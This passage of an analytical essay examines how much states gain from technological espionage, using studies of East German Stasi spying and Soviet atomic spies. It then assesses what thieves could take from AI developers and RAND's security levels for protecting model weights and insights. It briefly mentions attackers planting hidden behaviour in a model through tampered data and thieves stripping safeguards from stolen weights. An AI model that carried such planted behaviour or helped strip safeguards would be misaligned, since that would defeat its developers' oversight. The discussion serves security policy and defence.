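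Their explanation is that weapons have become vastly more complex. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they say that the imitator needs an advanced industrial base and that the tacit knowledge behind a modern weapon is spread over many people. Samuel Slater could memorize how to build a spinning mill and take that knowledge to America, but no single engineer could do the same with a stealth fighter. Small errors also matter more. Even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). A hacker might steal the exact shape of a turbine blade and still not know how to cast one that survives the heat.

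The argument is persuasive about fighters, but in the comparison with battleships, the countries differed as well as the weapons. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries and had excellent steelworks and shipyards. China was much further behind the United States when it began work on the J-20, so its longer delay may reflect that gap as much as the complexity of the aircraft.

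Jon Lindsay's article *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015) makes a related argument about hacking, calling China's ability to absorb stolen data "questionable", especially in the most advanced industries. His policy brief, which HuffPost republished as *Inflated Cybersecurity Threat Escalates US-China Mistrust*, adds that China struggled to gain an advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legitimately, and that petabytes of stolen files would be even harder to use. Somebody has to find the useful document among millions, translate it and get it to an engineer who understands it. AI can now do much of the searching and translating, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was in 2015, but the engineer still has to make the technology work.

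### China's later progress

The obvious reply is that China has since caught up with other countries in many industries, or overtaken them. The Chinese business school CKGSB's *China is determined to reduce its reliance on foreign technology* describes the country as cutting-edge in smartphones, drones and financial technology. Chinese factories make more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. Even in military aviation, where the Gillis' case was strongest, China showed J-20s with Chinese engines in 2021, and videos of two new tailless combat aircraft in flight appeared in December 2024. Anyone who concluded in 2018 that China couldn't catch up was too confident.

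Theft was at most one cause of the improvement in Chinese weapons. A witness testifying for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* credited sustained spending on research, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage", but nobody knows how much each contributed.

Theft probably deserves little of the credit for China's success in solar power. Shi Zhengrong, who founded the Chinese company Suntech, learned the technology openly while earning a doctorate in Australia. Chinese companies already led the market when, according to American prosecutors, Chinese army hackers broke into SolarWorld in 2012. Espionage may have mattered more in memory chips, if the South Korean prosecutors are right about CXMT, but the company also hired experienced engineers and spent heavily on equipment.

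Investment and theft also help each other. A country that trains engineers and builds factories will get more from the next document it steals, so the doubts the Gillis and Lindsay raised were strongest when China was furthest behind. A country's poor record of using stolen secrets twenty years ago is therefore weak evidence of what it can use now.

### When theft pays

Theft is most useful when the thief gets everything needed to make the technology work. The Tu-4's designers had whole aircraft to copy. The buyers of IBM computers also had whole machines, but they could not learn from them how to manufacture the circuits inside. What a thief needs therefore depends on whether they want to use the technology or produce more of it. Software is unusual because anyone who can run it can also copy it, and the same is true of an AI model's weights.

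It also helps the thief if the technology needs few parts that they can't make or buy. Slater needed wood, iron and a river, but Soviet industry could not supply the disks and integrated circuits that Ryad needed. Even a perfect chip recipe is of little use to someone who can't get the machines it requires, so export controls on equipment can limit what a thief gains from a secret that has already leaked.

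The East German and Soviet attempts to copy the same IBM computers show that the recipient's skill matters at least as much as the quality of the stolen material. A rival can gain some of this skill by hiring, which is one reason to worry more about a theft of documents when engineers from the company they were stolen from are moving to the rival that has them.

Finally, a stolen secret is less useful to a thief who is too far behind. BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the statistical study of East Germany, reports that spying was particularly effective in industries where the country was not far behind the West. But a thief who has almost caught up has less left to learn, which is roughly what James Woolsey meant when he said that most European technology wasn't worth stealing. The thief who gains most is probably a skilled competitor a few years behind, who can understand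 the secret and still needs it. In a fast-moving industry, such a thief also has to work quickly. Tupolev could spend two years copying the B-29 because the plane he was taking apart stayed the same, but IBM had released a new family of computers before the first Ryad went on sale.

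## How much past thieves gained: East Germany and the Soviet bomb

Governments rarely release the records that would show how much they gained from theft, but two Cold War cases are exceptions. East Germany left its files behind when it collapsed, and historians of the Soviet atomic bomb can use Russian archives, confessions and KGB cables that American codebreakers deciphered. Both countries were industrialized and, although they were behind the countries they stole from, had engineers capable of understanding much of the stolen material.

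### How the Stasi study works

Glitz and Meyersson's study of East Germany relies on SIRA, the database in which the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch recorded what its informants sent home. It survived the events of 1989 only by luck. According to the study's June 2017 draft, the database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information, each with a date, the informant's code name and some keywords. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied them, but half sent four items or fewer. The most prolific, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

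To match the items to industries, the economists took the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "optics", "IBM" and "nuclear power plant", and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. One matching keyword was enough to count an item towards an industry, so an item could count towards several. They placed about 150,000 items this way, and around 100,000 of those concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

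They then compared the items with each industry's total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much the industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same number of workers and equally valuable equipment, but one produces twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. Better technology raises TFP, but so do better management and a more reliable supply of parts.

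Economists estimate total factor productivity (TFP) indirectly, as the part of output that labour and capital don't account for. Glitz and Meyersson used a standard formula, output = TFP × capital^0.33 × labour^0.67. They had figures for output and workers but not for capital, so they estimated capital by adding up investment since 1950 and assuming that 6 percent of the capital wore out each year.

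The main regression asks whether East Germany caught up faster in industries about which its spies had recently sent more information. In simplified form, it is:

**Change in ln(W/E) = ρS + ηP − θ ln(W/E) + industry effect + year effect + error**

W and E are West and East German TFP in an industry, and the change is over the next three years. S is the number of items the Stasi received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. P, a proxy for ordinary research, is West Germany's lead in patent applications, also relative to output. The ln(W/E) on the right is the starting gap, included because an industry that is far behind tends to catch up faster even without spying. The industry effects account for lasting differences between industries, and the year effects account for events that affected them all.

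A fall of 0.05 in the natural logarithm ln(W/E) means that the ratio fell by about 5 percent. If espionage helped East Germany, ρ should be negative, and in the June 2017 draft it was −0.049. An industry that received one standard deviation more items (1.4 per million euros of output) therefore closed the gap by about 7 percent more over three years. ITIF (2022) gives a similar figure for the published article, 7.3 percentage points.

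### Did the spying cause the catching up?

The Stasi chose its targets, which makes this result harder to interpret. If it sent spies into industries that East German planners were already favouring, those industries might have caught up without espionage. If it sent them where East Germany was falling behind, the regression would make espionage look less useful than it was. A burst of West German inventions would also hide some of the benefit, because it would widen West Germany's lead while giving the spies more to steal.

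Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not planned. They first used informants who were already active in 1970. A chemist at a West German company could not easily start spying on optics, so where the informants worked in 1970 helps predict which industries the Stasi would learn about later, whatever it wanted by then. Using only this predicted flow, they estimated a somewhat larger effect, −0.066.

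They also estimated the effect using productive informants who stopped reporting. Some had probably retired or lost their jobs, and others were in danger of exposure. This estimate was −0.121, more than twice the original. The method would exaggerate the benefit if West German investigators had searched hardest for spies in the fastest-advancing industries. The economists found no evidence of that, but they kept the smallest of their three estimates as their main result.

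They also tested whether the Stasi's information predicted how fast 18 other developed countries caught up with West Germany. It should not have, since East Germany did not share it with them, and no country showed a statistically significant gain. The test is not conclusive, because the estimates for a few countries, including the United States, were as large as East Germany's but very imprecise. The finding that the information predicted faster productivity growth in East Germany and no change in West Germany is more convincing. The spying probably helped, but with only 16 industries it is hard to say precisely how much.

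### Why the estimates differ

The published figure of 13.3 percent is how much lower the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been without espionage. ITIF (2020), summarising an earlier version of the study, puts West German productivity at about 3.6 times East Germany's. If that is right, East German productivity was about 28 percent of the West German level and would have been about 24 percent without its spies.

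The drafts give smaller numbers, partly because they describe the effect in different ways.

| Version | Stated effect of having no espionage | Fall in the East-to-West ratio |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 draft | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | About 6% |
| August 2017 draft | Gap 9.5% larger | About 6% |
| Version summarised in January 2020 | East German productivity 10.3% lower | 10.3% |
| Published article, 2020 | East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% |

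The two 2017 figures are probably the same result measured in two ways. In the June draft, West German productivity in 1989 was 2.89 times East Germany's, a gap of 189 percent. Without espionage, it would have been about 3.07 times as high, a gap of about 207 percent. The ratio rises by 6.3 percent, which the draft loosely calls percentage points. The gap rises by roughly 9.5 percent, the figure Glitz and Meyersson gave in August.

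Measured in the same units, the published effect is more than twice the June estimate, even though the effect of each additional item hardly changed. The economists had apparently revised their productivity data, since West Germany's advantage grew from 2.9 times to 3.6 times. The 13.3 percent figure is the best available, but it evidently depends a good deal on how the economists reconstructed the East German economy.

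### A few good items

Most of what the spies sent made no measurable difference. From 1980 the Stasi graded many items for quality and rated only 2.8 percent of them "very valuable". In the June draft, each of these items had more than seventy times the effect of an average one. Items rated "average value", about two-thirds of the total, had no detectable effect. Items rated low in value also seemed to help, which suggests that some of the grades or estimates are unreliable. The published article also attributes the gains mainly to a small number of high-quality items.

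The top 5 percent of spies provided around 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information, according to a talk for the Hoover Institution (2024) by the economist Milan Quentel, who is working with Glitz on a further study. One of the best was Wilhelm Paproth, a systems engineer at IBM in Essen, who helped start East Germany's computer industry. His information saved an estimated 12 million euros a year in research costs. At the other extreme, a secretary in a West German public library photocopied books that anyone there could borrow.

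Each item had about twelve times as much effect in the quarter of cases closest to the leader in productivity as in the quarter furthest behind, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, earlier studies had found that ordinary research tended to help more in industries that were further behind.

The Stasi's choice of targets therefore looks questionable, because most of its information was about electronics, where East Germany was far behind. West German productivity in electronics was 376 percent higher in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The June draft estimates that the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent without espionage. But this estimate assumes that an item of information was worth the same in every industry, and the study's results suggest that items were worth less in an industry so far behind.

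Even on the draft's figures, the spies only slowed East Germany's decline in electronics. Meyersson said in a news story quoted by OODA Loop that industrial espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader."

### Did stealing replace research?

The historian Kristie Macrakis thinks that espionage damaged East German science in the long run and that easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research. She calls the country's computer programme as a whole "a fiasco" and cites its attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip as an example of how relying on espionage failed. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, the company in charge of the project, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. Informants supplied both in 1988, and East Germany produced a working chip that year but never managed to mass-produce it.

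Glitz and Meyersson found some support for her view. When the Stasi received more information about an industry, East German organisations in that industry applied for fewer patents over the next three years. The economists estimated that if East Germany had had no spies and had done more research of its own in response, the extra research would have made up for only about a quarter of the loss. Espionage therefore still benefited East Germany, although less than it seemed to.

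Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though. A factory using a stolen process had good reason not to apply for a patent, so research may have fallen less than patents did. On the other hand, three years is too short to show what happens to a country whose engineers spend their careers copying, so the study can't rule out Macrakis' longer-term explanation.

ITIF reports that the spying returned over 500 to 1, with an 11 million euro programme producing 5.8 billion euros in benefits. The June draft gives a similar comparison, but it sets the extra output of 1988, which resulted from nearly two decades of spying, against one year's operating budget. That budget also leaves out what factories spent on making the information useful, and probably the salaries of the Stasi's officers.

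The Stasi's own estimate was far lower. Horst Vogel, who ran its science and technology sector, put the benefit at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year in the late 1980s. At the unofficial exchange rate, that was about 340 million West German marks, compared with the economists' estimate of 7.3 billion. Vogel may have counted only the savings from new information, but he had little reason to understate the benefit.

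### What one country can show

East Germany was an unusual thief because it shared a language with its main target and had thousands of people there willing to help. Western export controls also kept it from buying much of what it stole, so espionage was probably worth more to it than to a country that could trade freely. Its productivity is hard to estimate because its prices were a poor measure of what goods were worth. The statistician Gerhard Heske reconstructed the output figures partly from unpublished official records, and from the prices of goods that were sold in both currencies around the monetary union in 1990. His figures are probably the best available, but any error in them would carry over into the study.

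East Germany stole technology successfully for twenty years and gained from it, but it still ended up far behind, and its economy failed. It would be unfair to blame the spies for this, since a planned economy with heavy debts had many other problems.

West German industry doesn't seem to have suffered. The two countries sold mostly in separate markets, so East German factories took few customers from West German ones even as they became more productive. Recent American victims may have suffered more. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied 164 publicly known incidents, 80 percent of which benefited China. Successful espionage reduced a company's revenue and research spending by about 40 percent within five years. Companies where the attempt failed showed no such fall.

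That is a surprisingly large loss, and some of it may reflect which cases become public. Companies may be more likely to go to the authorities when a theft has badly hurt them, and those that stop a thief may be better run in other ways. The study also found that American exports fell by 40 percent over ten years in the industries concerned, but found no evidence that China gained market share. Kao and Tadepalli are less confident of the results for whole industries, because Chinese exports also grew in industries where the espionage had failed, but a victim's loss is still a poor guide to how much the thief gained.

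### What the atomic spies passed on

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, had sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The most important spies were Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis and joined Britain's atomic programme. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He believed that the Soviet Union needed to keep up with the American work so that nobody could blackmail it after the war. Each man gave the Soviets the bomb's design without knowing that the other was spying.

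The Hiroshima bomb had a simpler design. A gun inside it fired one piece of uranium-235 into another to make a mass large enough for a chain reaction. But uranium-235 is rare and very hard to separate from the common form of uranium. Plutonium is easier to obtain because a reactor can make it from common uranium, but a gun is too slow for plutonium. The chain reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart before most of the plutonium had reacted.

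An implosion bomb solves this by surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once. The amount of plutonium needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density cuts the amount to a quarter. The Americans had to work out how to make the explosives squeeze the ball evenly, which was difficult. Two people passed the American solution to the Soviet Union.

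The stolen design was especially useful because it suited the Soviet Union's uranium. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality ore, and Soviet ore was poorer. Extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have been slow and expensive, but it was good enough for making the plutonium that the stolen design used. The design therefore helped the Soviets get round the Western attempt to control uranium.

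Other spies gave the Soviets more details of the process. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, handed over 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and information about a Canadian reactor. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, provided a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Fuchs and Hall also described ways of separating uranium.

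The American government itself published some of the most useful information in the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project released days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report left out important technical details, but it explained which methods of isotope separation the Americans had tried and how large the effort had been. Soviet managers used it as a checklist and taught thousands of engineers the basics from it. The stolen documents filled some of the gaps.

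### How much time the spies saved

The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, which means the spies saved it two or three years. Holloway thinks they would have saved more if Soviet leaders had taken their reports seriously during the war. He also argues that the Soviets could use the information only because their own physicists were so good. By 1941 these physicists had done much of the theoretical work on chain reactions.

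Holloway's dates are an expert's judgement, not the result of a calculation. What the Soviets did next gives them some support. In September 1951 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own design, which was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful. But its designers had already built and tested the copy, so the 1951 test doesn't prove that they could have had a bomb by then without the spies.

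Michael Gordin, another historian, is less sure that the stolen documents saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) he points out that Soviet scientists had to check and adapt everything they received, since it could have been wrong or planted by the Americans. They had reason to be careful, because they thought they might be executed if the first test failed. Gordin suggests that this checking may have used up the time the documents saved. He concedes, though, that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty".

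Checking an answer is usually quicker than finding it, so Gordin's argument seems too strong about the design. But the Soviet Union could not test a bomb until it had found and mined uranium, built a reactor and extracted the plutonium, and the reactor did not start until June 1948. A design that arrived in 1945 therefore could not have been tested much earlier than it was. The spies' information on reactors and separation might have shortened the wait, but it could not supply the uranium. A reasonable guess is that espionage saved two years, and one year would not be surprising.

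The stolen design was valuable partly because it was known to work. Stalin chose to copy the American bomb because he thought this would be the fastest and most reliable way to get one. With two independent copies of the design, his officials could commit enormous resources to one method. Without those copies, Soviet scientists might have had a bomb by 1951, or they might have followed a wrong idea and needed several more years.

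### What two years may have changed

American intelligence had estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The 1949 test therefore surprised Washington, and President Truman decided the following January to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The surprise was partly due to the spies, who had shortened the American lead without the Americans realising by how much.

The Korean War, which killed more than two million people, is the event most likely to have depended on when the Soviets got the bomb. Stalin had refused to support Kim Il Sung's plan to invade South Korea because he feared that the United States would intervene, but in 1950 he agreed. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue in *Spies* (2009), a history of Soviet espionage in America, that he did so partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If the Soviets had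 not had the bomb until 1951 or 1952, the invasion might have happened later or not at all.

But Stalin had other reasons to change his mind. The communists had won the civil war in China in 1949, and American troops had left South Korea. In January 1950 the American secretary of state described a Pacific defence line that left out Korea. Stalin might well have approved the invasion without a bomb. He did not think much of atomic weapons militarily, though he understood how much they mattered to the Americans. The early bomb seems to have made the war more likely, but it would go too far to say that the spies caused it.

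The world might not have been safer without the spies. Hall argued in 1995 that a longer American monopoly might have led to an atomic attack on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. His argument is convenient for a former spy but hard to disprove. Apart from any time the spying saved the Soviets, the discovery of Nunn May's espionage in 1946 increased distrust between the former allies just as they were discussing international control of atomic weapons. Those talks would probably have failed anyway.

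### Comparing the two cases

The two thefts look more alike if we measure them by how far they helped the thief catch up. Neither thief overtook its victim with stolen technology. In both cases, a small part of the material provided much of the benefit, and the recipients already knew enough to use it.

But getting a technology early has different effects in industry than in weapons. If East Germany got a better computer two years early, it had two years of extra output, and economists can try to estimate the value of that output. When a second country got the atomic bomb, governments changed what they were willing to risk, and the effects of a decision to go to war last beyond the date when that country would have built a bomb without stealing. We can therefore learn little from the 13.3 percent figure about how much a single theft can matter.

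A bomb was also easier to turn into an advantage than a computer industry. The Soviet Union needed only a few bombs at first, so engineers could assemble them by hand, and it would pay almost any price for them. East Germany needed to make memory chips by the million, at a cost its factories could afford.

The Soviet bomb shows how much a theft can change, but it is famous because it was so important, so it isn't a guide to the typical theft. Most items in the Stasi's database had no measurable effect. Collecting thousands of them may still be sensible for a spy agency that can't tell in advance which few will matter.

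## What can be stolen from an AI developer

A finished model is a set of files that anyone with the right computers can run, so a spy inside an AI developer would find it easier to choose what to take than the Stasi's collectors did. The developer also has research methods, training data and sometimes designs for chips and data centres. A rival can learn from the models' answers, which the developer sells to the public.

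### Model weights

Weights are billions or trillions of numbers stored in ordinary computer files. The developer keeps copies on the servers where it trains, studies and runs the model, and other companies may hold copies too. Amazon and Google, for example, run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), examines how to protect these files. It concentrates on weights because they combine the results of everything that makes a leading model expensive, including the data, the methods and the computing power. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which determines how the numbers fit together, and computing power. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from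 the weights, and RAND thought the computing power would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output.

A thief could therefore use the model almost immediately, or train it further to specialise it or remove its safeguards. The developer couldn't see what they were doing or cut them off. Few stolen technologies have been this complete. Copying a model file costs almost nothing, while hundreds of factories were needed to copy the B-29.

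The thief would still need chips. Just holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes around ten of the best AI chips. A medium-sized company could afford that, but serving millions of customers or running a large workforce of AI agents takes many thousands. The stolen model would also become outdated quickly, because leading developers release new versions every few months and the weights reveal only some of the methods used to make the model. The Soviet engineers who had IBM's computers faced the same problem when IBM released its next family of machines.

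This limitation matters less if the stolen model is good at AI research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for protecting the most advanced models, is meant mainly for a developer that has almost automated its own research. It assumes that by then models are increasingly valuable for the research they do inside the company rather than for what customers pay. A thief who took such a model would also get something like a research staff, if they had enough chips to run one.

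### Algorithmic insights

Two years later, RAND extended its work to algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes methods for initial training, for improving a model afterwards, and for making it cheaper or better in use. The same insight may exist in code, a design document, chat messages and the heads of everyone who works with it. Because engineers have to know these insights, a developer can't confine them to a few guarded servers as it can with weights.

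One estimate is that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A developer with a year's worth of methods that its rival lacked could therefore match the rival using roughly a third of the computing power. But the estimate measures the combined effect of all methods, including many of the best ones, which researchers published, so it can't be used to value any single secret.

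Someone who steals an insight still has to train a model, but they can use the insight in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A company that had stolen this method before it was published could have made any language model it trained much more useful.

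The company would still have needed a language model to apply the insight to, as well as chips, data and capable engineers. Good methods can reduce the amount of hardware a developer needs, but it still needs a lot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with far more expensive American models, but analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. An insight is therefore most valuable to a skilled competitor slightly behind the leader, the kind of thief who has gained most in the past. Someone without those resources could still sell the insight to a company that has them.

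Some insights give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks before rivals discover them, while others may stay valuable for years. Outsiders can sometimes see the idea in the product. For instance, once developers had released models that reasoned at length before answering, their rivals knew what to aim for.

*Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that a leading model's weights take up about 2 terabytes and that an important insight might fit into 1 kilobyte, about a paragraph of text (Dean, 2025). It puts the difference at around a million times, but by its own figures the weights are two billion times larger. Samsung's memory chip recipe, at twelve handwritten pages, was much longer than a paragraph.

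Model weights are easier to guard than their value might suggest, because they are large files and a monitoring system can detect and block very large transfers. Such a system will not detect an idea that is written in a paragraph or spoken in a conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party.

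Dean's kilobyte is a good measure of how little has to leak, but it is enough only for a reader who already knows the field. The British scientists who tried to build a laser from published articles failed, even though they had far more than a paragraph to work from. Some insights also take tens of thousands of lines of code to put into practice, and a paragraph won't include the experiments that went wrong.

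### Outputs and training data

A model's outputs are the easiest asset to obtain because the developer sells them. A rival that collects enough answers can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, which may or may not count as theft. The rival still needs chips, engineers and a model to train, and it learns little about how the original was made. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original. But distillation can save a great deal of research, and it works even for a company that couldn't break into the developer's servers.

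A developer can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning or refusing suspicious customers. It could also keep its best model to itself, but it would lose sales. Withholding the model becomes more attractive if the *SL5 Standard* is right about where the value of advanced models will come from.

Some training data is more valuable to a thief than the rest. RAND notes that developers often take data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a thief could collect much of it independently. The valuable data is the material the developer has made or commissioned, such as worked solutions written by doctors and programmers, or practice tasks with automatic grading. Contractors produce some of this material and may hold copies. A thief would still have to train a model on it, at considerable expense. The developer's method of choosing and cleaning the data, which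 RAND classes as an insight, may be worth more than the data.

Data also needs protection from tampering. The *SL5 Standard* lists a model's inputs among the assets to guard because an attacker who can alter them might plant hidden behaviour in the model. This would be sabotage, but the same access may also allow espionage.

### Chip and data-centre designs

Some AI developers, including Google, design their own AI chips, and others buy most of theirs from companies such as Nvidia. The designs are computer files that the designer shares with its partners and the manufacturer, usually TSMC. A thief could do almost nothing with them right away, because making the chips takes one of the world's most advanced factories, and export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the best machines for one.

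Data-centre designs are more useful to a thief who already has chips. They cover how to connect tens of thousands of chips, keep them cool, and continue a training run when some fail. Much of this is software. A country that can't buy the best chips may have plenty of weaker ones, and better ways of making them work together would help it straight away. But some designs will suit only the owner's equipment, so the thief's engineers would have to adapt them.

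### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

To protect these assets, a developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI developers. It sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, then defined five security levels, one intended to stop each class.

| Class and level | Attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Examples of what the level requires for weights |
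|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | Standard cloud security |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million | A programme to detect insiders; two independent layers of defence |
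| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The budgets don't include what the attackers already have. A state's hackers may have spent decades building tools and gaining access to communications networks, so one more operation costs them relatively little. An insider has much less money than the other attackers in class 3 but starts with access to the secrets, and RAND found that defending against insiders takes a similar investment to defending against the others.

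The most important step on the scale is probably from level 3 to level 4. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, so a developer at level 3 is exposed to operations these states run routinely. They reserve class 5 operations for a handful of targets. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of these, and in 2024 it said that nobody could yet build one.

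The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the measures at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered unnecessary or impractical.

RAND's figures for staff and money also describe attackers who worked without much help from AI. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did most of the tactical work. If an AI system can do much of the work of a ten-person team, a lone professional can reach the next class of attacker without spending much more. Defenders have AI too, so attackers may not have gained as much of an advantage as this suggests. But a developer that met level 2 in 2024 and has changed nothing since is probably no longer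 safe from the attackers that level was meant to stop.

The 2026 study keeps the attacker classes and adds a separate set of levels for insights. A developer could, for example, aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. The main defence for insights is to limit each person to those their work requires. This can be informal at level 2. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may know what, level 4 uses encryption to separate the groups, and level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive groups.

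### The risk from people

The experts in the 2026 study rated theft through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Such theft can rely on employees who talk too freely, former employees who remember their work, or staff tricked by outsiders into giving access. An amateur is unlikely to place a spy in a research laboratory but can still benefit from someone's mistake.

Only twenty experts took part, and RAND combined their yes-or-no answers into a five-point score. A high score means most of them thought a method was feasible, but the method may still fail more often than it works. The history of industrial espionage does support their concern, since Slater, Lowell and the researcher accused of taking Samsung's recipe all relied on access the owner had given them.

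AI tools may create a similar weakness. A developer's internal coding assistant may be able to read nearly all the company's code, so an employee who asks it an ordinary question could learn something the company meant to keep within another team. Security staff at leading developers told RAND they were increasingly worried about this.

### What the top levels would cost research

RAND thinks most developers could reach the first two security levels for insights without much disruption, and that many leading developers may already have taken most of the steps. At level 3, employees start to notice the restrictions, such as a ban on using their own devices for research.

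At level 4, the company would restrict staff's foreign travel, require them to report certain relationships, and review what they post on social media. Staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and two people would have to be present for work on the most sensitive insights. At level 5, staff could not work remotely on protected insights. They would need government-style security clearance and might have to live on site. The buildings alone could take years to construct and approve, and RAND expects that developers would need help from the government.

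Dividing up knowledge is especially harmful to AI research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The Manhattan Project faced a similar problem at Los Alamos. The laboratory had guards, censored mail and housing on site, but its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss the whole problem because he thought they would solve it faster. They succeeded, but Fuchs and Hall passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Stricter separation might have kept some of the design from the two men, but it might also have delayed the bomb.

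An AI developer also has to consider how long its secrets will last. If a rival would discover a method independently within three months, rules that slow all research by a fifth are a poor way to protect it. The same rules could be worthwhile for a method that rivals would need years to discover. The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that the top levels of security were expensive and that weaker measures wouldn't stop a determined state. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense.

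### How well developers protect themselves now

In April 2025 Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for protecting weights, mainly because around 1,000 people at a leading company could work with the weights. Dean thought Google might have been at level 3. Dean rated the protection of insights lower, and thought even a fairly amateur attempt might obtain something important. Dean made these estimates as an outsider, drawing partly on anonymous polls of security professionals.

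Developers' security commitments vary. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that some have promised to withstand crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3 on RAND's scale, while others have made no public commitment. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind used the scale to recommend level 2 for models that could give serious help to hackers or to people building weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

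Anthropic applies a standard called ASL-3 to its more capable models. Under this standard, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to the policy as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The standard covered theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not theft by states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

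The assessment gave Anthropic only 10 percent for setting measurable containment targets. The company had indicated roughly how much it would spend on containment but not what the measures had to achieve. The criticism is fair, because spending is a poor guide to whether a defence will hold. However, Anthropic has described some specific measures. When it first applied the standard in May 2025, it said it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights, which makes the weights harder to steal because they are so large.

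Anthropic's statements in late 2026 suggest that it no longer considers its existing security good enough for its next model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would use the time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" as well as the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month to guard against weight theft, probably the same delay. Such a delay is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a written policy, though it doesn't show which security level the company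 has reached.

Anthropic has also accepted some extra risk for the sake of oversight. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. They can check whether the company is behaving responsibly, but each is also another person who may learn its secrets.

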